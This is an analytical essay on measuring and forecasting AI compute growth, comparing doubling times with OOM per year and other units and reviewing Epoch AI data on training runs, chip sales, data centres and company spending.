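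If compute grew 5x in one year and 1.4x in the next, it would rise sevenfold in two years, which is one doubling every 8.5 months. The mean of 15 months does not match the growth over those two years. It is longer because 1/g is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and the average of such a function's outputs is at least as large as its output for the average input.

Over five years, the choice of average makes a large difference:

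| Summary of the two scenarios | Growth in five years |
|---|---|
| Mean doubling time (15 months) | 16x |
| Mean OOM per year (0.42) | 130x |
| Mean of the final amounts of compute | 1,565x |

The two scenarios lead to growth of 5.4x and 3,125x. The mean OOM rate gives the midpoint between them on a logarithmic chart. The mean of the final amounts gives the expected total number of FLOP, although nearly all of it comes from the faster scenario. The 16x figure has no obvious use.

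Unlikely slow-growth scenarios can dominate the mean doubling time. Suppose a forecast gives a 90 percent chance of 5x growth per year, a 9 percent chance of 1.4x and a 1 percent chance of 1.001x. At 1.001x, compute takes almost 700 years to double, and this one scenario raises the mean doubling time from about seven months to seven and a half years. If growth stops completely in that scenario, the mean is infinite, however unlikely the scenario is. By contrast, the mean growth rate is about 0.64 orders of magnitude per year whether growth in that scenario is 1.001x or zero, equivalent to a doubling every 5.6 months.

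A forecast that spreads its probability smoothly over many growth rates also has an infinite mean doubling time if it gives any real weight to rates just above zero, where doubling times are very long. This is true even if zero itself has no probability. If the forecast also allows negative rates, the mean is undefined, because the average then combines huge positive and huge negative values of T.

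The median is safer when all the possible growth rates are positive, because converting them into doubling times reverses the order of the scenarios but leaves the same one in the middle. If some rates are negative, the order no longer simply reverses, because a shrinking quantity has a negative doubling time, which sorts below even the shortest positive one. Forecasters can avoid all of these problems by averaging the growth rates and then converting the average into a doubling time.

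### How demographers dealt with slowing growth

Demographers used doubling times while world population was growing quickly, and had to reconsider them as growth slowed. The *Population Handbook* from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington, keeps doubling time as a vivid way to describe present growth, but says it "cannot be used to project future population size" because growth rates change over the decades that a doubling takes.

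In one of the handbook's examples, Poland's population grew only 0.08 percent in 2009, and at that rate it would double in about 875 years. Ukraine's population was shrinking by 0.4 percent a year. PRB doesn't give a halving time, but that rate implies one of about 170 years.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2019* gives a doubling time only for populations growing by more than 0.5 percent a year, so the longest it can report is about 139 years. This minimum excludes figures like Poland's, but the remaining ones can still be poor forecasts. World population growth in 2024 was well above the minimum and implied a doubling in 72 years, but the United Nations did not expect the population to double at all.

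Demographers base population projections on separate assumptions about births, deaths and migration. PRB reproduces a 2008 set from the United Nations with high, medium and low birth rates, which led to 10.5, 9.1 and 8.0 billion people in 2050. By then, the population would be growing by 0.8 percent a year, growing by 0.3 percent or shrinking by 0.2 percent. The corresponding times are a doubling in 87 years, a doubling in 231 years and a halving in 347 years. Few readers would guess from these times that the medium projection's growth rate is midway between the other two.

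Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) reports how long doublings of the world population actually took. The fastest, from 2.5 to 5 billion people, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987. Growth peaked in the early 1960s at 2.2 percent a year, a rate that would have doubled the population in 32 years if it had lasted. According to the projections it uses, the latest doubling will have taken about 100 years by the 2080s.

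Realised doubling times describe history accurately, but they respond slowly to changes in growth. In the 2080s, the backward-looking figure would be 100 years even though the population was about to stop growing. Our World in Data also lists how long the world took to add each billion people. This fell from 120 years for the second billion to 12 or 13 years for the fifth, sixth and seventh, and is projected to rise to 21 years for the tenth. The projections include no eleventh billion this century, so this measure also has no value once growth stops.

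### How epidemiologists dealt with peaks

Epidemiologists meet this problem more often because epidemics slow down and reverse within months. How they handle it depends on whether they count all cases so far or only new ones. *Methods to Estimate the Between-Population Level Effective Reproductive Number*, a study of foot-and-mouth disease in Vietnam, uses the time cumulative cases take to double. That time stays the same while an epidemic grows at a constant rate and lengthens when the epidemic declines.

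A cumulative count never falls, so it never has a halving time. If an outbreak produces the same number of new cases every week, the total grows linearly and its doubling time keeps getting longer, even though the outbreak is not shrinking. The doubling time of weekly new cases is undefined during such a period because their growth rate is zero.

Kamvar, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Epidemic curves made easy using the R package incidence*, split an epidemic at its peak. Their software fits one straight line to the logarithm of daily new cases before the peak and another after it. A rising line gives a doubling time and a falling line gives a halving time. In Zika data from two places in Colombia between September 2015 and January 2016, daily new cases doubled every 10.4 days before mid-November (95 percent interval 9.3 to 11.8) and halved every 14.4 days afterwards (12.7 to 16.6).

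Splitting the data avoids a single trend line that averages the rise with the fall and fits neither well. It works less well at the turning point, where growth is near zero and the two lines meet only approximately. The software finds the split by trying different dates and choosing the one that gives the best average fit on both sides. It therefore needs data from after the peak, so an epidemiologist in the middle of the rise cannot use it to predict how many doublings are left.

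## What do forecasters use instead of doubling time?

Some forecasters replace doubling time with another unit for the growth rate, such as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. A different unit can make the arithmetic easier and stay meaningful when growth stops, but it does not remove the assumption that growth is steady. Other forecasters predict a more concrete quantity, such as the size of the largest training run in 2030.

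### Orders of magnitude per year

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, called doubling time "a terrible metric" in September 2023. He was writing in *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, a thread he had started on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, and he recommended OOM per year instead. His main complaint was about arithmetic. Suppose the cost of training runs doubles every 0.6 years and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Training compute is the product of the two, so its doubling time is

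1 / (1/0.6 + 1/2.5) ≈ 0.48 years

Growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year are easier to combine mentally than doubling times, because the rates add when the quantities multiply. Spending grows by 0.50 OOM per year and compute per dollar by 0.12, so training compute grows by 0.62. The rates don't add when the quantities are summed. If two companies' compute grows at different rates, their combined compute grows at an average of the two rates, weighted by each company's share.

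Sevilla also wanted a quick way to estimate how long "effective" compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, would take to rise from 1e25 FLOP to 1e30. That is a gap of 5 OOM. In his example, hardware contributes 0.4 OOM per year, investment 0.1 and algorithms 0.5. The total is 1.0, so crossing the gap takes five years. He then said that if investment stopped growing, the pace would halve and the crossing would take ten years, but his figures do not give that result:

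| What stops growing | Remaining OOM per year | Time to cross 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 5 years |
| Investment (0.1) | 0.9 | 5.6 years |
| Hardware (0.4) | 0.6 | 8.3 years |
| Hardware and investment | 0.5 | 10 years |

He may have meant to attribute the 0.4 to investment, since budgets have grown faster than price-performance, but that would still leave 0.6 OOM per year and a wait of 8.3 years. The pace halves if hardware progress and investment growth both stop, in which case training compute itself would plateau.

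The mistake is easy to spot because the component rates should add up to the combined rate. Few readers would notice an error if the same three components were given as doubling times of 9 months, 3 years and 7.2 months, with a combined doubling time of 3.6 months.

Cancer researchers have had a similar argument and can test it on patient data. Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues compared doubling time with the continuous growth rate in *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level* (2009). One of their examples used 12 men's blood levels of PSA, a marker for prostate cancer, before and after treatment. On average, the growth rate fell from about 25 percent a month to 10 percent. In two of the men, PSA stopped rising and began to fall very slightly, which gave them doubling times of −155 and −646 months. Because of those two values, the average doubling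 time went from 4 months before treatment to about −60 months after it.

The same statistical test found a significant difference in growth rates (p < 0.002) but not in doubling times (p = 0.1). Doubling times can therefore hide a slowdown in a group when some members stop growing. Mehrara and colleagues chose examples in which the two measures disagreed, so their paper does not show how often this happens.

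### Percent, factors and doublings per year

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Sevilla that change per unit of time is easier to work with than time per unit of change. But he weakly preferred doublings per year, because one doubling a year is already fast growth, "doubling" is an ordinary word, and he thought the arithmetic was easier. He allowed that people, especially policymakers, might find factors of ten more intuitive. In his unit, training compute for frontier language models is growing by 2.3 doublings per year.

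A commenter posting as Gavin suggested giving the factor per year alongside the factor per decade, such as 1.4x and 28x. He objected to OOM because he thought few people would correctly interpret a fraction like 0.1 OOM, which is 26 percent growth. Giving both factors helps readers see how slow growth compounds. At the current trend of 5x per year, the factor per decade would be nearly ten million, which might make readers ask how long the trend can last.

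Sevilla answered that Epoch AI's dashboard already used the factor per year by default, and he agreed that the public would understand it better. He still preferred to think in logarithms. He worried that people would take "100x" more compute to mean that GPT-4 was 100 times better than GPT-3, while "2 OOM" (two orders of magnitude) would give them a more realistic impression, though he was not sure.

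Economists usually report percent growth, which is convenient because small percentages nearly add. If two factors grow 3 percent and 2 percent, their product grows 5.06 percent. Adding doesn't work for large percentages. Training costs have risen about 250 percent a year and chip performance per dollar 49 percent. These add up to 299 percent, but together they imply that training compute has grown about 420 percent a year.

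| Unit | Current trend | No growth | Halving every year | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent per year | 400% | 0% | −50% | Reading 400% growth as 4x |
| Factor per year | 5x | 1x | 0.5x | Reading two years at 5x as 10x, when it is 25x |
| Doublings per year | 2.3 | 0 | −1 | Reading half a doubling as 1.5x, when it is 1.4x |
| OOM per year | 0.70 | 0 | −0.30 | Reading 0.5 OOM as 5x, when it is 3.2x |
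| Doubling time | 5.2 months | undefined | −1 year | Reading a change from 70 to 140 years as a large slowdown, when growth fell from 1% to 0.5% |

Every unit except doubling time has a value when growth is zero. The factor per year is slightly awkward in that case, because "grew 1x" sounds like growth. Epoch AI mixes units. On its dashboard, it gives the improvement in chip performance per dollar as both 1.49x and 49 percent per year, but it uses factors for faster trends.

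The choice of unit also affects how large a change in growth seems. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, discusses the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, as estimated by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The doubling time for task length fell from 7 months to about 3.5 months. This doubled the growth rate in OOM per year but roughly tripled the factor per year, from 3.3x to more than 10x. Halving a doubling time always squares the factor per year, and doubling it takes the square root. If the doubling time for training compute went from 5.2 to 10.4 months, growth would fall from 5x to 2.2x per year.

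### The case for keeping doubling time

Even Sevilla grants that doubling time is intuitive and familiar to researchers and policymakers. Readers who know Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, can see at once that doubling every five months is much faster.

There is experimental evidence that doubling times help people understand growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment from March 2020 in which 459 students at Swiss universities read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. One group read that cases grew 26 percent a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Both groups had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days without a calculator.

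The correct answer is about one million. The median answer was 15,000 in the group that saw the percentage and 256,000 in the group that saw the doubling time. Both medians are far too low, but counting ten doublings is easier than multiplying by 1.26 thirty times.

Two more groups estimated how long it would take to reach one million cases. The median answer in both groups was the correct one, 30 days. Among students who saw the percentage, 42 percent overestimated the time, compared with 21 percent of those who saw the doubling time.

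Students found it harder to estimate the effect of a slowdown. If public health measures lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight, they would prevent about 984,000 cases in the first 30 days, but the students' median estimate was 82,000. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, analysed the same experiment and found that students underestimated the effect of a slowdown by more than their errors about steady growth would predict. Again, students answered more accurately when asked about time. The measures would delay the millionth case by 50 days, which was the median answer among students who saw doubling times.

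The experiment supports using doubling times rather than percentages, and asking when something will happen rather than how much there will be. It did not test factors or OOM per year.

Another argument for doubling time is that people easily recognise a longer one as a slowdown. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 6x per year in 2023. Growth later fell to 2.5x per year, which lengthened the doubling time from under five months to nine. Smaller slowdowns are harder to notice. If growth in training compute fell from 5x per year to 4x, the doubling time would lengthen by only about 25 days, from 5.2 months to 6. After five years, though, training compute would be about a third of what it would have been at 5x.

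Epoch AI's dashboard now lets readers switch between factors, doubling times and OOM per year, but its headlines still often use doublings. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in headlines for *Data Insights*, its series of short findings, that new AI computing capacity was "doubling every 9 months" and that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. In November, it used factors to compare the growth of compute spending at Anthropic (4x per year) and OpenAI (3x).

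Doubling time suits the coding-agent figure well. Doubling every month equals growth of 4,096x per year, but reporting the annual rate would suggest a whole year of growth that nobody has observed.

### The same forecast in every unit

While growth is positive, these units convert exactly into one another. Forecasting that training compute will double every 5.2 months until 2030 is the same as forecasting growth of 5x or 0.7 OOM per year over that period. Each forecast extends the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. Sevilla's five-year crossing also depends on effective compute growing by 1.0 OOM in each of those years.

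Mehrara and colleagues recognised this limit in their own preferred measure. They wrote that no single value can describe a tumour's growth if that growth is not exponential.

OOM per year is still more convenient when a forecaster expects one component to slow, because they can simply subtract the slowdown from the total. It also works when growth is zero. But it doesn't show when growth will slow or by how much, so the forecaster has to supply that separately.

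### Levels, dates and additions

The simplest alternative is to forecast how much computing capacity there will be on a given date. For example, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The largest known data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million. The Hyperion forecast would mean the same thing whether or not anyone built a larger data centre afterwards.

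Extrapolating from a growth rate gives a different answer. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings from 1.5 million H100-equivalents would give 6 million in early 2028. For that to be correct, someone would have to build a site larger than Hyperion.

Levels also make it easier to check a forecast against physical limits. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost of the hardware used in the largest training run in 2030 under three scenarios: $30 billion (conservative), $200 billion (median) and $1 trillion (aggressive). Epoch AI originally used about $300 billion and $2 trillion for the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered them after calculating how much electricity all the AI training in those scenarios would need. It could not have found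 the problem from the historical growth rate in spending, about 3x per year, without calculating the level of spending it led to.

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off at $30 billion. Forecasters can describe that plateau by its level, since it has no doubling time.

Forecasters can also estimate when compute will reach a threshold. Epoch AI projects that the first model above 1e28 FLOP will arrive in 2027 in its aggressive scenario, 2028 in its median scenario and 2029 in its conservative one. Such dates are useful to regulators and others who have to prepare for models of a particular scale. Students in Schonger and Sele's experiment also did best on questions about when a threshold would be reached.

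A threshold date has the same weakness as a doubling time, because the time until the next doubling is the time until compute reaches a threshold of twice its present level. If compute levels off below the threshold, the date never comes, and the average wait across scenarios that include this one is infinite. Forecasters can avoid this by giving the probability that compute will reach the threshold by a certain year. A 60 percent chance by 2030, for instance, leaves a 40 percent chance that compute reaches it later or never.

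Forecasters can also use absolute additions, such as the computing capacity that companies install each quarter. This measure still works when companies install nothing. The main danger is confusing additions with the stock, which is all the capacity in existence. If the world has 10 million AI chips and companies add 2 million every quarter, additions are not growing, but the stock rises 80 percent in the first year, to 18 million, and 44 percent in the second. Epoch AI's headline about a doubling every nine months refers to additions. If additions levelled off, total computing capacity would keep growing as long as companies installed more chips than they retired.

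### Counting models above a threshold

Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, set compute thresholds, so it matters how many models will exceed them. To estimate this, Epoch AI first projects the compute of the largest training run from spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest run much as they have been since 2010. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release each year, draws that many models from that distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

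In the median scenario, the number of notable models above 1e26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario has 61 by 2030 and the aggressive one has 528.

The cumulative count of models above 1e26 FLOP is a poor indicator of a plateau. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest run has levelled off, but the count still reaches 61 because developers keep releasing models above that threshold and the total cannot fall.

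Epoch AI's scenarios differ partly because some assume that the number of notable models released each year grows by a constant amount, and others that it grows by a constant percentage. The conservative scenario uses a straight line and has 68 new models in 2030, while the median scenario uses an exponential and has 162. Which curve fits past releases better depends on the start year. The line fits better from 2010 to 2024, with a BIC of 59 against 71 (lower is better), but the exponential fits better when the data start in 2000, with 112 against 124.

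Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes. The table shows their median projections for models above 1e25 FLOP, with doubling times calculated from each year's growth.

| End of year | Models above 1e25 FLOP | Added during the year | Doubling time |
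|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | | |
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 12 months |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 months |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 20 months |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 24 months |

The doubling time for the number of models becomes twice as long over this period, even though the number added each year more than doubles. Kumar and Manning also assume that total AI compute keeps growing by about 4.1x per year, so this longer doubling time is not evidence that compute is growing more slowly. The 90 percent interval for 2028 is wide, from 103 to 306 models.

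Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest training run so far. The median number released within one order of magnitude of it stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. If the largest run stopped growing, other developers would have time to catch up, so this number would probably rise. But it could also rise because more companies could afford large training runs, so a rise would be only weak evidence of a plateau.

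Both projections passed tests against past data, but Epoch AI's test was more demanding. Epoch AI fitted a simplified version of its model to data up to 2022, then predicted the number of new AI models in 2024 above each of four thresholds. The average error was 5 AI models, or 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had used data from those same years to fit their model.

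### Effective compute and pretraining loss

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. Unlike training compute, it includes improvements in algorithms, which let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations. If algorithms are four times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 1e26 FLOP counts as 4e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI reports that estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x per year. With training compute growing 5x per year, these estimates imply that effective compute grows 9x to about 27x per year. If training compute levelled off but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still double every 5 to 14 months.

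That calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, which may be wrong. Epoch AI notes that algorithmic progress and hardware investment seem to have grown together in recent years. It left algorithmic progress out of its projections because there was little evidence on how such progress affects investment.

Pretraining loss reflects both compute and algorithms. Companies first "pretrain" a language model to predict text, then train it to be a useful assistant. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare progress and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own record as a first step.

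Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed that record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 per year, after February 2026. The later rate comes from less than a year of data.

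A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered loss a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. But loss reflects both efficiency and compute, so it could keep falling even if training compute levelled off. It therefore cannot replace a direct estimate of how much compute developers use.

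Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Kaplan (2026) points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the equivalent record for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Two models with the same pretraining loss could therefore have used very different amounts of total compute and differ greatly in what they can do.

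## Is growth in training compute already slowing?

Growth has clearly slowed in one measure of AI compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x per year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. Other measures show no clear slowdown. For the largest training runs, developers have published too little since mid-2025 for outsiders to tell whether growth has slowed.

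In the table, inference means running finished models for users.

| Series | Growth | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | 5x per year | since 2020 | Few figures after mid-2025 |
| AI chips sold each quarter (additions) | 2.5x per year | since 2024 | Sales jump with each chip generation |
| All AI chips sold so far (stock) | 3x | 2025 | Companies had not installed all of them |
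| Largest data centre | 3.3x per year | since August 2024 | A few large steps |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4x per year | 2023 to 2025 | Includes inference |
| Spending on compute | Anthropic 4x, OpenAI 3x per year | latest estimate, November 2026 | Includes inference and price changes |

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's estimate of 5x per year would hardly change if growth had stopped in July 2025. A least-squares line depends mostly on growth in the middle of a period and very little on growth near the ends. Suppose compute grew exactly 5x per year from the start of 2020 to July 2025, then stayed flat until November 2026, with models spread evenly over time. A line fitted to the whole period would still show growth of 4.3x per year (a doubling every 5.7 months), which is within Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x.

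The size of the largest known training run is a more direct test. If the record had grown 5x per year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, it would have passed 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. Epoch AI's summary page still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but parts of the page are out of date. It also lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre, although Meta's Prometheus overtook that site in May 2026.

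Training compute figures for newer models are guesses or missing. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and the rough estimate for it is 1.3e27 FLOP, a little below the 1.7e27 that the trend from Grok 4 would give for that month. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below Grok 4's to well above the trend. A similarly rough estimate for Spud, an OpenAI model from March 2026, is about 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6, nor has SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) published one for Grok 5.

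Missing disclosure could easily explain the flat record. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Even the Grok 4 figure depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, according to Epoch AI. Data is also missing for models outside the frontier. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, and only 44 of them had known training compute.

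Companies have also had enough hardware for larger runs. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which had the capacity of 200,000 H100 chips in early 2025, could do that much work in about 51 days. The newer Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle do it in a week. If no run since Grok 4 has used more compute, every company with that much capacity has chosen to use it for something other than a larger training run.

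OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another such step would have required about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

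OpenAI instead gave a smaller model more training after pretraining. Epoch AI argues that doing the same with GPT-4.5 would have required more testing and data than OpenAI had time for, given pressure from competitors.

GPT-5's smaller size is weak evidence of a slowdown across the industry. At 5x per year, compute takes 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold, so a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been due in early 2026 at the soonest. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, but the chip shortage he described eased quickly. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and 200,000 chips would have been about 12 percent of them.

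OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. Raschka (2026) takes this as evidence that progress in pretraining continues, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, Spud combined two years of research, and OpenAI then used a backlog of computing capacity to scale up quickly several times.

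If gw is right, one leading developer's pretraining compute plateaued until early 2026, and some of the recent acceleration is a one-off. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. The loss figures are consistent with it, but better algorithms with little extra compute could also explain them.

### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Even if developers disclosed more, analysts would still have to decide which compute to count. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a series that tracked only pretraining would miss the compute used for it.

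The shift to reinforcement learning can also distort the growth rate of total training compute. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining at 5e26 FLOP and increases reinforcement learning tenfold, from 5e25 to 5e26 FLOP. The total rises only 1.8x, from 5.5e26 to 1e27 FLOP. A second tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total 5.5x. Compute would seem to grow slowly and then surge, although reinforcement learning grew by the same factor both times.

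Reinforcement learning may already have used nearly as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4. At that point, reinforcement learning compute can no longer grow quickly without making the whole training run much more expensive. Epoch AI researchers quoted in Transformer thought its growth rate could not last much more than a year.

In its projections of the number of large models, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If developers keep improving the same base models instead of pretraining new ones, the count will level off even if they use more compute every year.

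A developer's total computing capacity can grow quickly even when its largest training run does not, because figures for single runs leave out experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. During that period, OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

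OpenAI's total compute also grew faster than the part it used for research and training. Research and development took about half of the total in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. If the 2024 share was two-thirds, for example, compute for research and development grew 3.4x in 2025 while total compute grew 4.5x.

### New chips and the stock of chips

The fall from 6x to 2.5x per year is the clearest slowdown in any of these series. It partly reflects an unusual starting point, because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. This further slowdown, if real, may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recognised any revenue from it by the quarter that ended in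 July 2026.

New chip generations can change the figures quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The number of chips rose only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful ones. Doubling every quarter would be growth of 16x per year, but one product change is too little evidence to extrapolate that rate. Similarly, an apparent slowdown just before Rubin sales begin may not reflect the longer trend.

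Epoch AI has also reported that global AI computing capacity grew 3.3x per year from 2022, with an interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted this trend to the compute sold each quarter, so the figure describes growth in additions rather than in the total stock. The 2.5x figure also describes additions, and the two differ largely because the 3.3x figure includes the surge of 2023.

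The stock itself tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while yearly additions grew 2.7x, as Epoch AI estimates. These figures imply that companies bought about 13.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024. The stock's growth over a year depends on how large the additions are compared with the stock at the start:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year / stock at the start of the year)

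This formula leaves out retired chips. The table applies it to two hypothetical futures, one where yearly additions keep growing 2.5x and one where they stay at 13.3 million.

| End of year | Stock, growing additions | Growth in the year | Stock, flat additions | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 3.0x | 20 million | 3.0x |
| 2026 | 53 million | 2.7x | 33 million | 1.7x |
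| 2027 | 137 million | 2.6x | 47 million | 1.4x |
| 2028 | 345 million | 2.5x | 60 million | 1.3x |

When additions grow at a steady rate, growth in the stock approaches the same rate. The 3x growth in 2025 therefore partly reflects earlier years, when additions grew faster. If additions stayed flat at 13.3 million a year, the stock would take three years to triple again. If companies also replaced every chip after five years, the stock would level off at about 67 million at the end of 2029.

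Epoch AI estimates that each dollar buys about 49 percent more computing power every year, so the amount added each year would grow even if spending on chips stayed flat. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level, additions in 2026 would still have been 1.49 times as large as in 2025, and the total stock of computing power would have doubled.

Sales also run ahead of the capacity that developers can use, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The sales figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws from company earnings reports, analysts and the press.

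### The largest data centre

The record for the largest data centre rises in steps, so its doubling time depends heavily on the dates chosen. The table shows the doubling times implied by the past records and projections that Epoch AI published in June 2026.

| Period | Record at start and end (H100-equivalents) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 470,000 to 490,000 | 3 years |
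| February to March 2026 | 490,000 to 690,000 | 7 weeks |
| July 2026 to October 2027 (projected) | 1.1 million to 2.0 million | 17 months |
| October to mid-November 2027 (projected) | 2.0 million to 3.5 million | 8 weeks |
| August 2024 to January 2028 (partly projected) | 80,000 to 3.7 million | 7 months |

Looking only at July 2026 to October 2027, growth would seem to have slowed sharply. Six weeks later, when a site opens in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, it would seem faster than ever. Measured growth is zero between one record and the next. Over the whole period, the average doubling time is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found in past data.

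Even that longer trend is uncertain because it depends on so few sites. Epoch AI refitted it 1,000 times, randomly changing the estimated capacities and opening dates each time, and got growth rates mostly between 2.3x and 5.1x per year. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 10 and 5 months.

By November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million. With the same dates as in the table, the step to 2.0 million would imply a doubling time of 3 years instead of 17 months. Growth looks slower only because the starting point is higher, since Google's Goodnight, the site projected to reach 2.0 million, is no smaller or later than before.

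At the higher figure of 1.5 million, Colossus 2 seems to have arrived early, because Epoch AI's trend line does not reach that level until about December 2026. If no larger site opens until October 2027, the record will fall well behind the line, which will be near 4 million by then. Epoch AI expects the record to return to the trend when the Cedar Rapids site and Meta's Hyperion open. But Hyperion's projected 3.7 million would still be below the line, which passes 5 million by January 2028.

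These openings are only plans, and the data centers projected to set records have already changed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months later, Epoch AI's list of future records omitted the site.

Other measures of large sites do not show a slowdown either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, slightly slower than the recent data-centre record. A data centre may contain several separate clusters, so the comparison is loose, and the largest data centre may not host the largest training run.

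The record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips perform more operations per unit of energy. Power is growing about 2.3x per year and computing capacity 3.3x, so chips account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.4 per year.

### What companies spend

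Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is growth of about 4x per year. Growth has been faster in recent quarters. Spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, which is equivalent to 16x per year. The rise to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to nearly 8x per year. The annualized growth rate therefore roughly halved, but was still well above the long-run rate.

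OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Its spending is growing more slowly than Anthropic's, but from a higher level.

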